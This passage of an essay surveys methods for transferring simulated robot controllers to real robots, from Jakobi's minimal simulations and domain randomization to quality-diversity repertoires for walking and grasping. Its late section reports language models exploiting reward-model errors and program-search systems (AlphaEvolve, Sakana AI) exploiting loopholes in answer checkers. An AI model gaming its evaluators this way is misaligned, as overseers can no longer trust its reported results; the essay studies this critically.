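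On this account, a controller will transfer if it meets two conditions. It must be "base set exclusive", meaning that it uses the base set and ignores everything else in the simulator. It must also be "base set robust", meaning that it still does the task when the model of the base set is somewhat inaccurate. The method for breeding such controllers has three steps:

1. The designer lists the base set and builds a simulator around it.
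2. The program changes the implementation aspects so much from one trial to the next that a controller relying on them can't do well every time.
3. The program also changes the base set from trial to trial, but only by about as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong.

Each controller's score is its average over several trials, so consistent controllers have the advantage.

The changes have to happen between trials. In an earlier experiment by Jakobi and two colleagues, the simulator added more noise in every trial than the real robot experienced. Some controllers evolved to make use of the noise and failed badly on the real robot, where there was less of it.

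Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably does the task, even if it moves quite differently from the simulated one. This standard is more lenient than requiring a small performance gap, but it is what someone who needs a working robot cares about.

### A maze with no junction

The first test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. It had to drive down the stem of a T-shaped maze, detect a light on one side, and turn towards that side at the junction.

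The simulator was about 300 lines of code and modelled a straight corridor, with no T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the stem, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. Behind the robot was a solid wall where the real maze would have an opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials the wall gave the highest possible sensor readings and in others low or random ones, so a controller did well only if it ignored whatever was behind the robot. The program also varied the starting angle, the length of the stem, the response of the wheels and sensors, and the width of the corridors (between 13 and 23 cm).

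Evolution took about four hours on a 1990s workstation and would have taken an estimated 17 months on the real robot. Jakobi then ran one controller 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest was 11 cm wide, narrower than any corridor in the simulator.

### Better than evolution on the real robot

In the second, harder test, a camera hung from a gantry and moved like a small wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square. Other researchers at the same university had already evolved controllers for this task on the real machine. Those controllers worked about 80% of the time under suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely when the researchers hung up lamps that flickered at different rates.

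On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, a point on the black wall nearly always read between 0 and 13, and a point on a white shape read 14 or 15. Jakobi kept only these two brightness ranges reliable in the simulator, rather than trying to reproduce the flickering. Within each range, the readings changed over time in some trials, changed only when the robot turned in others, and stayed fixed in the rest. Points on the floor and ceiling could have any value. The simulator also shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and tilted the camera's view, because the real robot had a warped mirror.

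The resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials under the flickering lamps. The robot ran out of time in three of the five failures, and another occurred while Jakobi's body was blocking some of the light.

So a very crude simulator produced a better controller than the real laboratory had. Thompson's evolved circuit suggests why. It worked only over the range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and the earlier gantry controllers had likewise evolved under only one kind of lighting. Testing in reality exposes a solution to real physics, but perhaps only under the conditions present during the tests.

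The comparison is confounded, though, because the successful controller also used a different kind of neural network. Jakobi first tried the earlier kind in the new simulator, and repeated runs produced no reliable controller. This illustrates the method's main drawback. The more the simulator varies, the harder it is for any controller to do well in it, and beyond some point no successful controller evolves.

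### Choosing what to vary

Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gives no general method for deciding which features to hide under noise, or how to add the noise. They argue that the technique therefore takes many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning, which an automatic search is supposed to avoid. For legged robots in particular, they say, it is hard to know what noise to add.

Jakobi largely concedes the general point. He says his guidelines fall short of a recipe, and he considers identifying the implementation aspects, which can be "subtle and hard to spot", the hardest part of the method. His record on legged robots is better than the objection suggests, since he reports that a minimal simulation also produced controllers that made an eight-legged robot walk smoothly and turn away from obstacles. But the Khepera and the gantry robot rolled or slid across flat surfaces, and Jakobi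 could write down in a few lines what their tasks depended on. A walking robot's feet interact with the ground in ways that are much harder to list.

### Domain randomization

Reinforcement learning now uses a similar idea under the name of domain randomization. Instead of looking for the controller π with the best score in one simulator, the program looks for the one with the best average score over many versions:

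maximise E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Here ξ is one complete setting of the simulator's parameters, J_ξ(π) is the controller's expected score under that setting, and p is the distribution of settings the designer chose. Aljalbout and colleagues list what researchers commonly vary, including masses, delays, sensor noise, object properties, textures and lighting.

Averaging also makes it harder for a lucky solution to win. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 equally good gaits looked 32 cm better than it was, because the simulator's error on each gait had a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the errors were independent across 25 versions of the simulator, the average would have a standard deviation of only 2 cm, and the winner would look about 6 cm better than it was. Averaging would not reduce any error that all 25 versions share.

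The difficulty is choosing how widely to vary each parameter. Suppose that gait A walks at 0.40 metres per second when the friction coefficient (a measure of grip) is at least 0.6 and falls over when it is lower. Gait B walks at 0.25 metres per second on any floor. If every value in the range is equally likely, the averages are as follows:

| Range of friction in training | Average speed of A (m/s) | Average speed of B (m/s) | Gait chosen |
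| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |

If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.7, training on the widest range makes the robot 0.15 metres per second slower, a loss of more than a third of the available speed. If the real value is 0.55, only the widest range produces a robot that can walk. The middle range includes 0.55, but the program still chooses A, which falls there, because A is fast enough elsewhere to make up for it. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller works in every version it trained on. Scoring each gait by the version in which it does worst would select B for both of the wider ranges. Adversarial training takes a similar approach by having a second program learn which disturbances disrupt the first.

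A single controller could contain both gaits, A and B, and switch between them without a separate trial of each if it could estimate how slippery the floor is. One method in the survey, rapid motor adaptation, trains a network to infer the properties of the robot's surroundings, using simulations in which the true values are known. The controller then adjusts the robot's movements to the estimate.

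Aljalbout and colleagues also describe several ways to automate the choice of ranges, which partly answers Mouret and colleagues' objection to Jakobi. One method, from the team that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the controller succeeds. Others estimate the ranges from data recorded on the real robot, but different settings can fit the same data equally well. For example, if a block is hard to push across a table, the block may be heavy or the table may be rough, so sensible ranges have to cover both explanations. A person still has to decide which parameters to vary.

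### How far single policies get

Domain randomization has a strong record. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to some of the most impressive results in robotics, including hands that manipulate objects with their fingers, four-legged robots that walk and drones that race at the level of human champions. They also report that controllers for humanoid walking and assembling parts transferred successfully. In general, these projects trained one controller for one goal and did not need a repertoire of alternative solutions.

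This seriously challenges the second claim made for novelty search. Controllers trained for a single goal often work on real robots, including some far more complicated than those in the repertoire experiments, so crossing the reality gap does not require a diverse set of solutions. Supporters of diversity can claim at most that it helps in some cases or sometimes takes less effort.

But these successes don't show that randomization alone is enough. The survey cites the same racing drone and some of the same four-legged robots as examples of careful system identification, in which engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match. It generally recommends making the simulator as accurate as possible first, then using methods such as randomization to handle any remaining gap. It also reports mainly what worked, so it gives little idea of how often randomized controllers fail.

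The recipe ends with testing the controller in reality, adjusting the simulator and training again. A team that repeats this loop five times tests five solutions on the real robot, but it makes each one in response to the failure of the last. This is probably a better use of real trials than testing a fixed set of solutions, as long as there is time to retrain. But a robot that loses a leg far from its laboratory may have to choose from the solutions it already has.

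### Learning where to trust the simulator

The maps of the four-legged robot's gaits showed that its simulator was quite accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, whereas randomization treats a simulator as unreliable for every behavior. Mouret and colleagues proposed identifying the accurately simulated gaits and searching only among those.

They define a transferability function, which takes a description of a solution and returns its transferability. Computing it exactly would mean running every solution on the robot, so their program estimates it from about ten real trials:

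1. It evolves a population of 40 gaits in simulation. For each gait, it records the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, it takes the gait that differs most from the rest, runs it on the real robot and measures how far the real path departs from the simulated one.
3. It predicts the mismatch for every other gait from the gaits tested so far, giving more weight to those that behave similarly in simulation.
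4. It selects for simulated distance and predicted transferability as two separate objectives, using Pareto dominance.
5. After 200 generations, it returns the gait that goes farthest in simulation among those whose predicted transferability is above a threshold set by the user.

The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average. Suppose one tested gait had a mismatch of 10 cm and another had 90 cm, and a new gait is twice as far from the second as from the first. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, as is common, the first gait counts four times as much as the second, so the predicted mismatch is (4 × 10 + 90) / 5 = 26 cm.

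Ten trials may be enough to learn where a simulator goes wrong. In many simulators, for example, robots jump impossibly high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on height would identify most of those gaits. Predicting the distance each gait really covers would be much harder, because the program would have to learn much of the physics of walking, and ten trials are far too few for that.

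Mouret and colleagues compared this approach with four others on the four-legged robot, with at least ten runs of each:

| Method | What it did on the real robot | Result in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transferability approach | About 10 tests during the search | Best of the five |
| Simulation only | Ran the final gait | 411 mm on average |
| Simulation, then local search | Adjusted the final gait in 10 steps | Significantly better than simulation only, but much worse than transferability |
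| Learned model of the real distance | About 10 tests to train the model | Better than simulation only, but not significantly better than searching on the robot |
| Search on the robot itself | 20 tests | Worse than transferability |

The transferability approach's lead was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.006). *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports its result for this robot as 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, after 11 real tests.

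This problem was easy, with only two parameters and many good gaits, and 20 tests are very few for a search that uses only the robot. The approach also didn't find the best gaits, which cover about 1.5 metres in reality. Its scoring can lose good gaits because it measures how closely the two paths match. A gait that does better in reality than in simulation therefore counts as transferring badly, and the program may discard it. Still, the approach has since worked on six-legged and two-legged robots with no more than 25 real tests, according to Cully and Mouret.

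It also avoids the objection to minimal simulations, because nobody has to list the simulator's faults in advance. If the real feet slip, the real path departs from the simulated one, and the method predicts that similar gaits will transfer less well. But it can miss a fault that affects only gaits unlike any of the ten it tested.

### A repertoire in which every gait has to transfer

A diversity algorithm can also select for transferability. Cully and Mouret did this for a six-legged robot that had to walk to any point around it. They think evolved walking controllers have had little influence on robotics partly because most only walk in a straight line, which is no use for a real mission. Evolving a separate controller for each destination would be slow, since existing methods took from 20 minutes to dozens of hours for each one. At 20 minutes each, 300 destinations would take 100 hours.

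Their algorithm evolves the whole repertoire in one run. A search for a straight gait produces many gaits that curve to one side, and normally throws them away. Here the program keeps them, because each reaches a different place. It selects for three objectives at once:

- The novelty score uses the point that the gait reaches in simulation as its descriptor.
- The local quality rank works as in novelty search with local competition, with quality measured by properties such as stability or accuracy.
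- The local transferability rank compares the gait with the same neighbours on how well the program expects it to transfer.

The program occasionally tests a gait on the real robot and updates its estimates of transferability. A better gait can later replace one in the archive that reaches the same point.

The variety in this repertoire has a different purpose from the variety in Intelligent Trial and Error, where a damaged robot needed any gait that would carry it forward and thousands of gaits could stand in for one another. This robot needs a different gait for each destination, so a gait for walking backwards can't replace a failed gait for turning sharply left. Because of this diversity, hundreds of gaits have to transfer to reality instead of one.

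Cully and Mouret report that after a few dozen short tests on the real robot, the algorithm had produced several hundred gaits and the robot could reach every point in its range. Most of the gaits must therefore have entered the repertoire based on the estimates, without a real test. This is good evidence that a small number of real trials can guide the search for a large repertoire.

Ranking transferability only among neighbours has the same advantage as local competition. Sharp turns may be harder to simulate than straight walking, so a single ranking for the whole population would tend to remove them. But the most transferable solution in a neighbourhood may still transfer badly. If every sharp turn makes the feet slip, the program will keep the one that slips least, and the robot will miss its target.

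### Errors nobody thought to vary

Supporters of diverse solutions can fairly object that domain randomization protects only against errors in the properties someone thought to vary. A program can draw the mass of each leg at random in every trial, but if the simulator treats the legs as rigid, they are rigid in every trial, and nothing in training favors controllers that can cope with a leg that bends. Aljalbout and colleagues list several effects that simulators commonly leave out, such as worn parts and overheating motors.

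The reply is weaker than it looks, because training against one error often protects against others. Jakobi left momentum out of the Khepera simulator, yet the real robot succeeded in every trial, apparently because the simulator randomly varied how the wheels responded. Similarly, a walking robot trained with motors of varying strength may cope with a weak battery, even though nobody simulated the battery. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a method that chooses its randomization ranges to compensate for effects missing from the simulator. Such protection works only if the missing effect resembles something the controller has met, which is hard to know before the real test.

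A repertoire made in the same simulator doesn't account for bending legs either, but some of its gaits may happen to put little load on the legs, and real trials can pick those gaits out. If all walking puts enough load on the legs to bend them, every gait in the repertoire will have the problem. A randomized controller might fail for the same reason, but the designer could then add bending to the simulator and retrain the controller.

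The two approaches can also work together. In the earlier calculation, a shared flaw made all the solutions fail half the time, and otherwise each worked with an independent chance of 0.4. Suppose that randomization reduces the chance of a shared flaw from 0.5 to 0.2 and changes nothing else:

| | One solution | Five solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed simulator | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Randomized simulator | 0.32 | 0.74 |

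With these made-up figures, trying five solutions helps more than randomization does, but doing both helps much more than either alone. Randomization also raises the limit on what a larger set can achieve, from 0.5 to 0.8.

The main obstacle is computing time. Scoring every gait in ten versions of the simulator would increase the time needed to build the map for the six-legged robot in Intelligent Trial and Error from two weeks to about 20 weeks on the same computer.

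## Do different solutions fail for the same reason?

Randomization leaves some errors in a simulator, and a varied set of solutions offers several chances of avoiding them. A larger set helps less if every solution shares the same flaw. Supporters of diversity expect failures to be mostly independent, because solutions that work in different ways should rely on different things. But there are several ways a diverse set could still rely on the same fault, or collect more faults than an ordinary set would.

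### Novelty as a bug finder

Programmers mostly check a simulator on the movements they expect to see, so its worst errors tend to occur in movements nobody expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers whose searches found such errors. One simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but fast movements gave creatures energy from nowhere.

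A limb that swings like a frictionless spring shows why. Its energy should stay constant, but at every step the Euler method multiplies it by

1 + (2πfh)²,

where f is the number of swings per second and h is the length of the step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which a researcher might never notice. A limb that twitches ten times a second multiplies its energy about fifty-fold in the same time.

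In another case, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing time. Evolution produced tiny creatures whose feet sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the feet out, and the creatures used the push to vibrate across the floor.

Novelty search can favor such creatures because they land far from where others have stopped. On the straight track used earlier, a robot that stopped at 8 had a novelty score of 5.5. A robot that "exploded" and landed at 500 would score 497.5, about 90 times as much. The next explosion would probably land somewhere else and also score highly, so the program could keep breeding exploding robots for a long time. An objective function that rewarded stopping near a goal at 10 would give them all very low scores.

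However, this depends on the descriptor. If it records the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground, no two behaviours can be very far apart, however fast the robot flies. Novelty search also doesn't reward a bug that raises a solution's score without changing its recorded behaviour, whereas an objective-driven search will exploit it. MAP-Elites is exposed to both kinds of bug, because it keeps a solution either for filling an empty cell or for scoring well.

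MAP-Elites can also spread reliance on one simulator bug across a whole map. Suppose a bug in the simulated floor adds 0.2 metres per second to almost any gait that exploits it. Once one gait does so, its modified copies spread to nearby cells, where they beat gaits that don't exploit the bug but are up to 0.2 metres per second faster in reality. The finished map could contain thousands of gaits that use the legs differently but all rely on the same bug.

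If the bug affects only some kinds of solution, a diverse set can still include solutions that don't rely on it. The vibrating creatures needed small bodies to get the long time steps. In a map with body size as its descriptor, the cells for small creatures would have filled with gaits that exploited the bug, but the cells for large creatures should have kept gaits that did not.

### A lucky winner in every cell

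Bad solutions can enter a map through luck as well as by exploiting a bug, because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell, called the elite, and some of those scores are lucky. The map for the six-legged robot in Intelligent Trial and Error took 40 million trials to fill about 13,000 cells, or roughly 3,000 trials per cell. If all the gaits in a cell were equally good and the simulator made an independent, normally distributed error on each, the elite's score would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. The score of the single best gait out of 40 million would be about 5.5 standard deviations too high. Nearly every gait in the map is therefore overrated, though a typical elite is overrated by less than that single best gait would be.

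Luck can also put a solution in the wrong cell. Suppose each clumsy gait has a 1% chance of stumbling in a way that carries the robot to a remote spot. After 300 such gaits, the chance that at least one has filled the cell for that spot is about 95%. If the program runs that gait again, the robot will almost certainly end up somewhere else.

Manon Flageat and Antoine Cully have measured this effect in simulated tasks with random noise. They run every elite in a finished map many more times, then place it in a new map according to its average behaviour and score. The corrected maps have fewer occupied cells and lower scores than the originals. One remedy is to score every candidate on the average of several runs, which multiplies the number of runs needed. Their Deep Grid algorithm instead keeps several solutions in each cell and regularly replaces some of them, so a solution can't keep its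 place forever because of one lucky run.

Luck of this kind makes each solution less likely to work, but it doesn't make them fail together. If one gait won its cell through a lucky stumble, we can't infer anything about the winner of the next cell. A robot that can test several gaits therefore just needs some extra trials to find one that works.

A deterministic simulator causes a different problem. It repeats any error exactly, so running a solution again cannot reveal the error unless something in the simulator changes. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis propose that simulators should report a confidence level for each result, for example by running the same behaviour many times with different friction and measuring how much the outcome varies. They expect low confidence for fast, dynamic movements and for those that rely heavily on one feature of the surroundings.

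### Different in what respect?

Two solutions can be far apart in behaviour space and still depend on the same thing. Robotic grasping provides clear examples. In a series of published studies, a research group in Paris tested grasps from diversity algorithms on robot arms. Each grasp was a fixed sequence of arm movements that ended with the gripper closing on an object and lifting it.

*E2R* (Huber, Sane and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into approaching the object and gripping it. Once the algorithm has found a grip that works, it can vary the arm's approach while leaving the grip almost unchanged, and most of the new movements will also succeed in simulation. A hundred such movements may cover much of the space around the robot, but if the grip only works because the simulated mug has too much friction, all of them will fail on the real mug. The algorithm therefore also rewards new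 positions and angles of the gripper at the moment of contact, which makes it more likely that the grasps depend on different parts of the object.

A later study lists what went wrong when grasps that had worked in simulation failed on real robots. Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, identified five common causes. The last column adds which grasps each one would be expected to affect:

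| Cause | What happened | Grasps it should affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | The simulator gave each object a single level of friction, although real objects have several textures | Those on the slippery parts |
| Contact | The simulated gripper could push into part of an object and lift it | Those that use the overlap |
| Mass | The simulator placed an object's weight wrongly, so the gripper could tip it up from one side and catch it in the air | Potentially most grasps of that object |
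| Shape | The digital model of a padlock included parts that the real one lacks | Those that hold the missing parts |
| Fragility | The grasp worked only under exactly the simulated conditions | Individual grasps, for separate reasons |

Most of these errors are local. A grasp on a mug's handle does not depend on the friction of its rim, so spreading grasps over an object's surface should help with these local errors. Gripper position is a good descriptor because the errors also vary with position. It protects much less against an error in weight distribution, which matters wherever the gripper holds the object.

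In *One Solution Is Not All You Need* (2020), Saurabh Kumar and colleagues tested whether differences between policies were useful for walking and running. They trained a network to perform a task in several distinguishable ways, rewarding variety only when performance was close to the best they had achieved. They then added obstacles, pushes or motor failures, tried each way of moving and kept the best one. The chosen policy generally held up better than a single policy from standard training. However, they ran these tests in the same simulator they had used for training, so the tests could not reveal any faults in its physics.

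### Grasps on real arms

*Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories through Behavior Shaping* (2022) was the first grasping study with hardware tests. It introduced an algorithm called NSMBS, which searches for novelty in several descriptors and rewards new ways of holding an object only after the grasp has succeeded. The success test also rules out some cases in which the gripper and the object overlap, so the search could not exploit them.

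NSMBS produced varied grasps. A Baxter robot learned to hold a mug by the handle, to pinch the rim with one finger inside, and to put its whole gripper inside and push outwards. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times for each of five objects, picked ten grasps at random from each successful run and tried them on a real Baxter. The share that worked ranged from 8% each for a gamepad and a toy bowling pin to 30% for the mug. The gamepad was heavy and had moving parts that the simulator did not fully represent, and that kind of error could affect many different grasps.

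These figures have no comparison group on the robot, so they don't show whether variety helped. But they show that a large repertoire can contain many working grasps despite a low success rate. For the mug, about one in 14 of the movements the program tried in simulation would have worked in reality, and the program could try more than 100,000 movements in a few hours. Someone would still have to find the working ones, and testing movements at random on a robot is slow.

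*E2R* compares two levels of diversity. NSMBS tends to search close to the first grasp it finds, whereas E2R covers much more of the object and the space around it. Huber and colleagues drew grasps at random from both repertoires and ran each one three times on a Baxter robot. With an apple, 54% of the grasps from E2R worked, against 37% from NSMBS. With a can of chips, whose simulated weight distribution was wrong, the figures were 12% and 7%.

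The test was lenient because a grasp passed if it worked in at least one of three trials. A grasp that works one time in five would pass almost half the time. More variety did not make the average grasp worse, although Huber and colleagues had expected a search for diversity to find more ways of exploiting the simulator. The wrong weight distribution appears to have hurt both repertoires badly, as expected of an error that affects most grasps.

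Huber and colleagues mention in passing that 2% of the grasps from one run of NSMBS on the mug worked on the real robot, compared with 60% from a separate run. This difference is the best evidence on shared failure. They explain that NSMBS builds each repertoire around its first successful grasp. Many of the related grasps will also work if that first grasp is physically sound, but most will fail if it exploits an error in the simulator.

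Suppose that someone can try ten grasps, and that grasps from the same run otherwise succeed or fail independently:

| Source of the ten grasps | Chance that at least one works |
| --- | --- |
| One of the two runs, chosen at random | 0.59 |
| Both runs, five grasps from each | 0.99 |
| Imaginary grasps that each have an independent 0.31 chance | 0.98 |

The average success rate is 31% in every row. Taking all ten grasps from one run gives a much lower chance of success because they share an ancestor, even though the program selected them for being different. Taking them from both runs avoids this problem. Huber and colleagues chose these two runs as an illustration, so the usual difference between runs is probably smaller. But the example suggests that independent starting points may matter more than variety within a run, and an ordinary objective-driven search can also get independent starting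 points by restarting.

### Selecting for robustness in a grasp repertoire

The 2023 study used three robots and 32 objects to test 7,183 grasps that had succeeded in simulation, and 34% succeeded in reality. Two of the three algorithms that generated the grasps selected only for diversity, and 31% and 33% of their grasps worked. The third, a version of MAP-Elites that also selected for stable grasps, reached 41%. This is some evidence that selecting only for diversity keeps more solutions that depend on simulator errors. The gap is fairly small, though, and the trials were not evenly balanced across robots and objects. Baxter performed 6,815 of them, including more of those with difficult objects.

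Huber and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which grasps would work. They ran each grasp 100 times in simulation while shifting the object by a few millimetres, adding noise to the joints and varying the friction, and counted how often the grasp held. This score correlated only weakly with success on the real robots (r = 0.27 on average), accounting for about 7% of the variation.

On a Franka Research 3 arm, choosing grasps by this score made a large difference:

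| Grasps tried on the Franka arm | Share that worked |
| --- | --- |
| The five least robust in simulation | 38% |
| Random choice | 44% |
| The five most robust in simulation | 60% |
| The five most robust after a second search for robustness | 84% |

For the last row, they started a second run of MAP-Elites from the original repertoire, with the robustness score as its measure of performance. The least robust grasps did nearly as well as random ones, so the score was better at identifying good grasps than bad ones. All these percentages are rough, since the main study included only 177 grasps on this arm.

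After the second search, the best grasps held in almost every simulated variation, yet 16% still failed in reality. The variations changed the object's position, the joints and the friction, but not the distribution of weight, which Huber and colleagues had identified as a common cause of failure. They suggest varying that too, but consider doing so realistically an open problem.

These results support combining diversity with robustness. They are weaker evidence for diversity itself, because every row comes from a diversity algorithm and the improvement comes from selecting for robustness. A search for a single robust grasp might have done just as well.

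In *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity*, Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2024) study a simpler problem, looking only for positions in which a gripper can hold an object and leaving out the arm's approach. They score each grasp by how many shakes it withstands in simulation. The diversity algorithms covered far more of the possible grasps than standard random sampling did. They also report that grasps from their method transferred to a real two-fingered gripper and a real four-fingered hand while remaining diverse. Variety therefore need not prevent transfer, though these results don't show that it helps.

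### Swarms of robots

For comparison, research on robot swarms has tested ordinary objective-driven search on real robots. A swarm is a group of simple robots that work together without central control. The usual way to program one automatically is to evolve a neural network in simulation for a given task. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested several leading methods of this kind in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. The networks did well in simulation but badly on real robots. The differences between methods seen in simulation also disappeared, so choosing the method with the best simulated results would not have helped.

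Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) tried a different approach, called Nata. A quality-diversity algorithm first produces a repertoire of small neural networks, each with its own behaviour, without reference to any particular task. For each new task, Nata selects a few of these networks and determines when a robot should switch between them. The researchers tested Nata on three tasks, in simulation and with real robots. The supplementary material, *Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors* (2022), lists three methods for comparison. EvoStick evolves one network for the whole task, while Chocolate and Arlequin also assemble controllers from ready-made parts.

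Hasselmann (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis that Nata outperformed the evolved networks and crossed the reality gap "relatively better". At first sight, this is what supporters of diversity predict, since the method with the diverse repertoire beat the objective-driven one on real robots.

Hasselmann, however, argues that methods which assemble parts transfer well because they restrict what a robot can do. A search that can only combine ready-made behaviours has fewer opportunities to fit the simulator's errors than one that can adjust every connection in a network. Arlequin also outperformed the evolved networks, although its parts did not come from an automatically generated repertoire. So most of Nata's advantage could come from assembling ready-made parts, whether or not they were generated automatically.

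Nata also uses its repertoire differently from the six-legged robot in Intelligent Trial and Error. It chooses the networks in simulation and gives the robots one finished controller, so the robots cannot try alternatives and keep the one that works. If the chosen networks share a flaw with the rest of the repertoire, this process will not reveal it.

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) searches only for novelty, without giving the swarm a task. A neural network learns to summarise what a swarm does, novelty search looks for swarms with unfamiliar summaries, and a clustering program picks out representative behaviours for the user. The researchers built earlier lessons about transfer into their simulator, and report that they could deploy the behaviours it found directly on inexpensive real robots. This shows that novelty search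 need not fill a collection with behaviours that exploit simulator bugs. But since the researchers improved the simulator first, the successful transfer may have little to do with the variety of the behaviours.

### Several judges instead of several solutions

Another way to try to avoid shared errors is to vary the evaluator. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score answers. A language model trained against one reward model for long enough finds answers that score well but that people dislike. Using an ensemble of reward models should make such answers harder to find, because they would have to score well on every model in the ensemble.

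In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested this and found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training (pretraining) than when they differed only in the final stage. Even in the better ensembles, members shared errors, such as scoring answers higher when they were formatted as lists, and the language model learned to exploit these errors.

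The arithmetic resembles that of the shared flaw. If each of n reward models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error of their average has standard deviation

√(r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging five scoring models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error to 0.45 of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 0.77, and no number of models can bring it below 0.71. Training the models more differently lowers the correlation and therefore this limit, which adding similar models cannot do. A search also selects for the errors that remain after averaging. A language model trained against the average score will move towards answers that all the scoring models overrate, because errors they do not share largely cancel out.

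Most searches for computer programs use a single evaluator to score every candidate. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and builds on a varied archive of earlier programs. In 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner described using it on dozens of mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in the programs that checked its answers, for example where a checker accepted approximate solutions too easily, so they made the checkers stricter.

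Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a similar experience in February 2025, when it announced a system that evolved faster programs for graphics chips, saying it had achieved speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon noticed that some results were wrong, and the company confirmed that the system had found a way around part of the test for correct output.

Both systems kept collections of different programs, but programs that exploited loopholes still reached the top. A varied archive would help only if some of its programs solved the problem without exploiting a loophole and researchers could tell which ones. Such programs may become rare, because a language model given a high-scoring program can copy its trick into one with a quite different structure, so the trick can spread further than it would through random mutation. But the published examples mostly concern individual exploits and don't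 establish how much of an archive typically shares one. Researchers could easily measure this by correcting a checker, running every archived program through it again, and counting how many keep their scores.

### The missing experiment

None of these hardware tests compares a diverse set with the obvious alternatives on equal terms. Such a comparison would give the same simulator, the same computing time and the same number of real trials to three competitors:

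- a diverse set from one run of a quality-diversity algorithm
- the winners of many separate runs of a single-objective search
- one policy trained with domain randomization

Each team would get, say, 20 real trials to use as it liked. The teams with the diverse set and the repeated runs would use them to find their best member, while the team with the single policy could use them to adjust its simulator and retrain. Fresh trials would then measure how well each team's final choice worked. Without these, a lucky success among the first 20 would favour whichever method had the most candidates to try.

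The experiment should also record every success and failure. If all the solutions in a sample fail together more often than the earlier formula for independent failures predicts, the diverse solutions share flaws. The same calculation for the repeated runs would show whether restarting a search produces more independent failures than running one search for diverse solutions. For example, it would have shown the difference between drawing all the mug grasps from one of the two NSMBS runs and drawing them from both.

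Grasping would be a good place to start, because a trial is short and a failed grasp rarely damages the robot. Testing three methods on 30 objects, with 20 trials per method on each object, would take 1,800 trials, plus the fresh trials at the end. Huber and colleagues have already run almost four times as many. Thirty objects would be enough to distinguish a method that succeeds on 18 from one that succeeds on 27, but not from one that succeeds on 22.

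For a fair comparison, the single-objective searches would need help finding a first grasp. Most random movements never touch the object and so receive no reward, which is why researchers turned to novelty search for grasping. In simulation with the Baxter, an evolutionary search that selected at random found a grasp in 12% of its runs, compared with 84% for ordinary novelty search. Each single-objective run could therefore start from a different grasp found by a short novelty search, then optimize only for robustness. If the best grasps from those runs worked as well in reality as the diverse set, novelty search would be useful for finding the first grasp, but there would be little reason to maintain a large repertoire afterwards.
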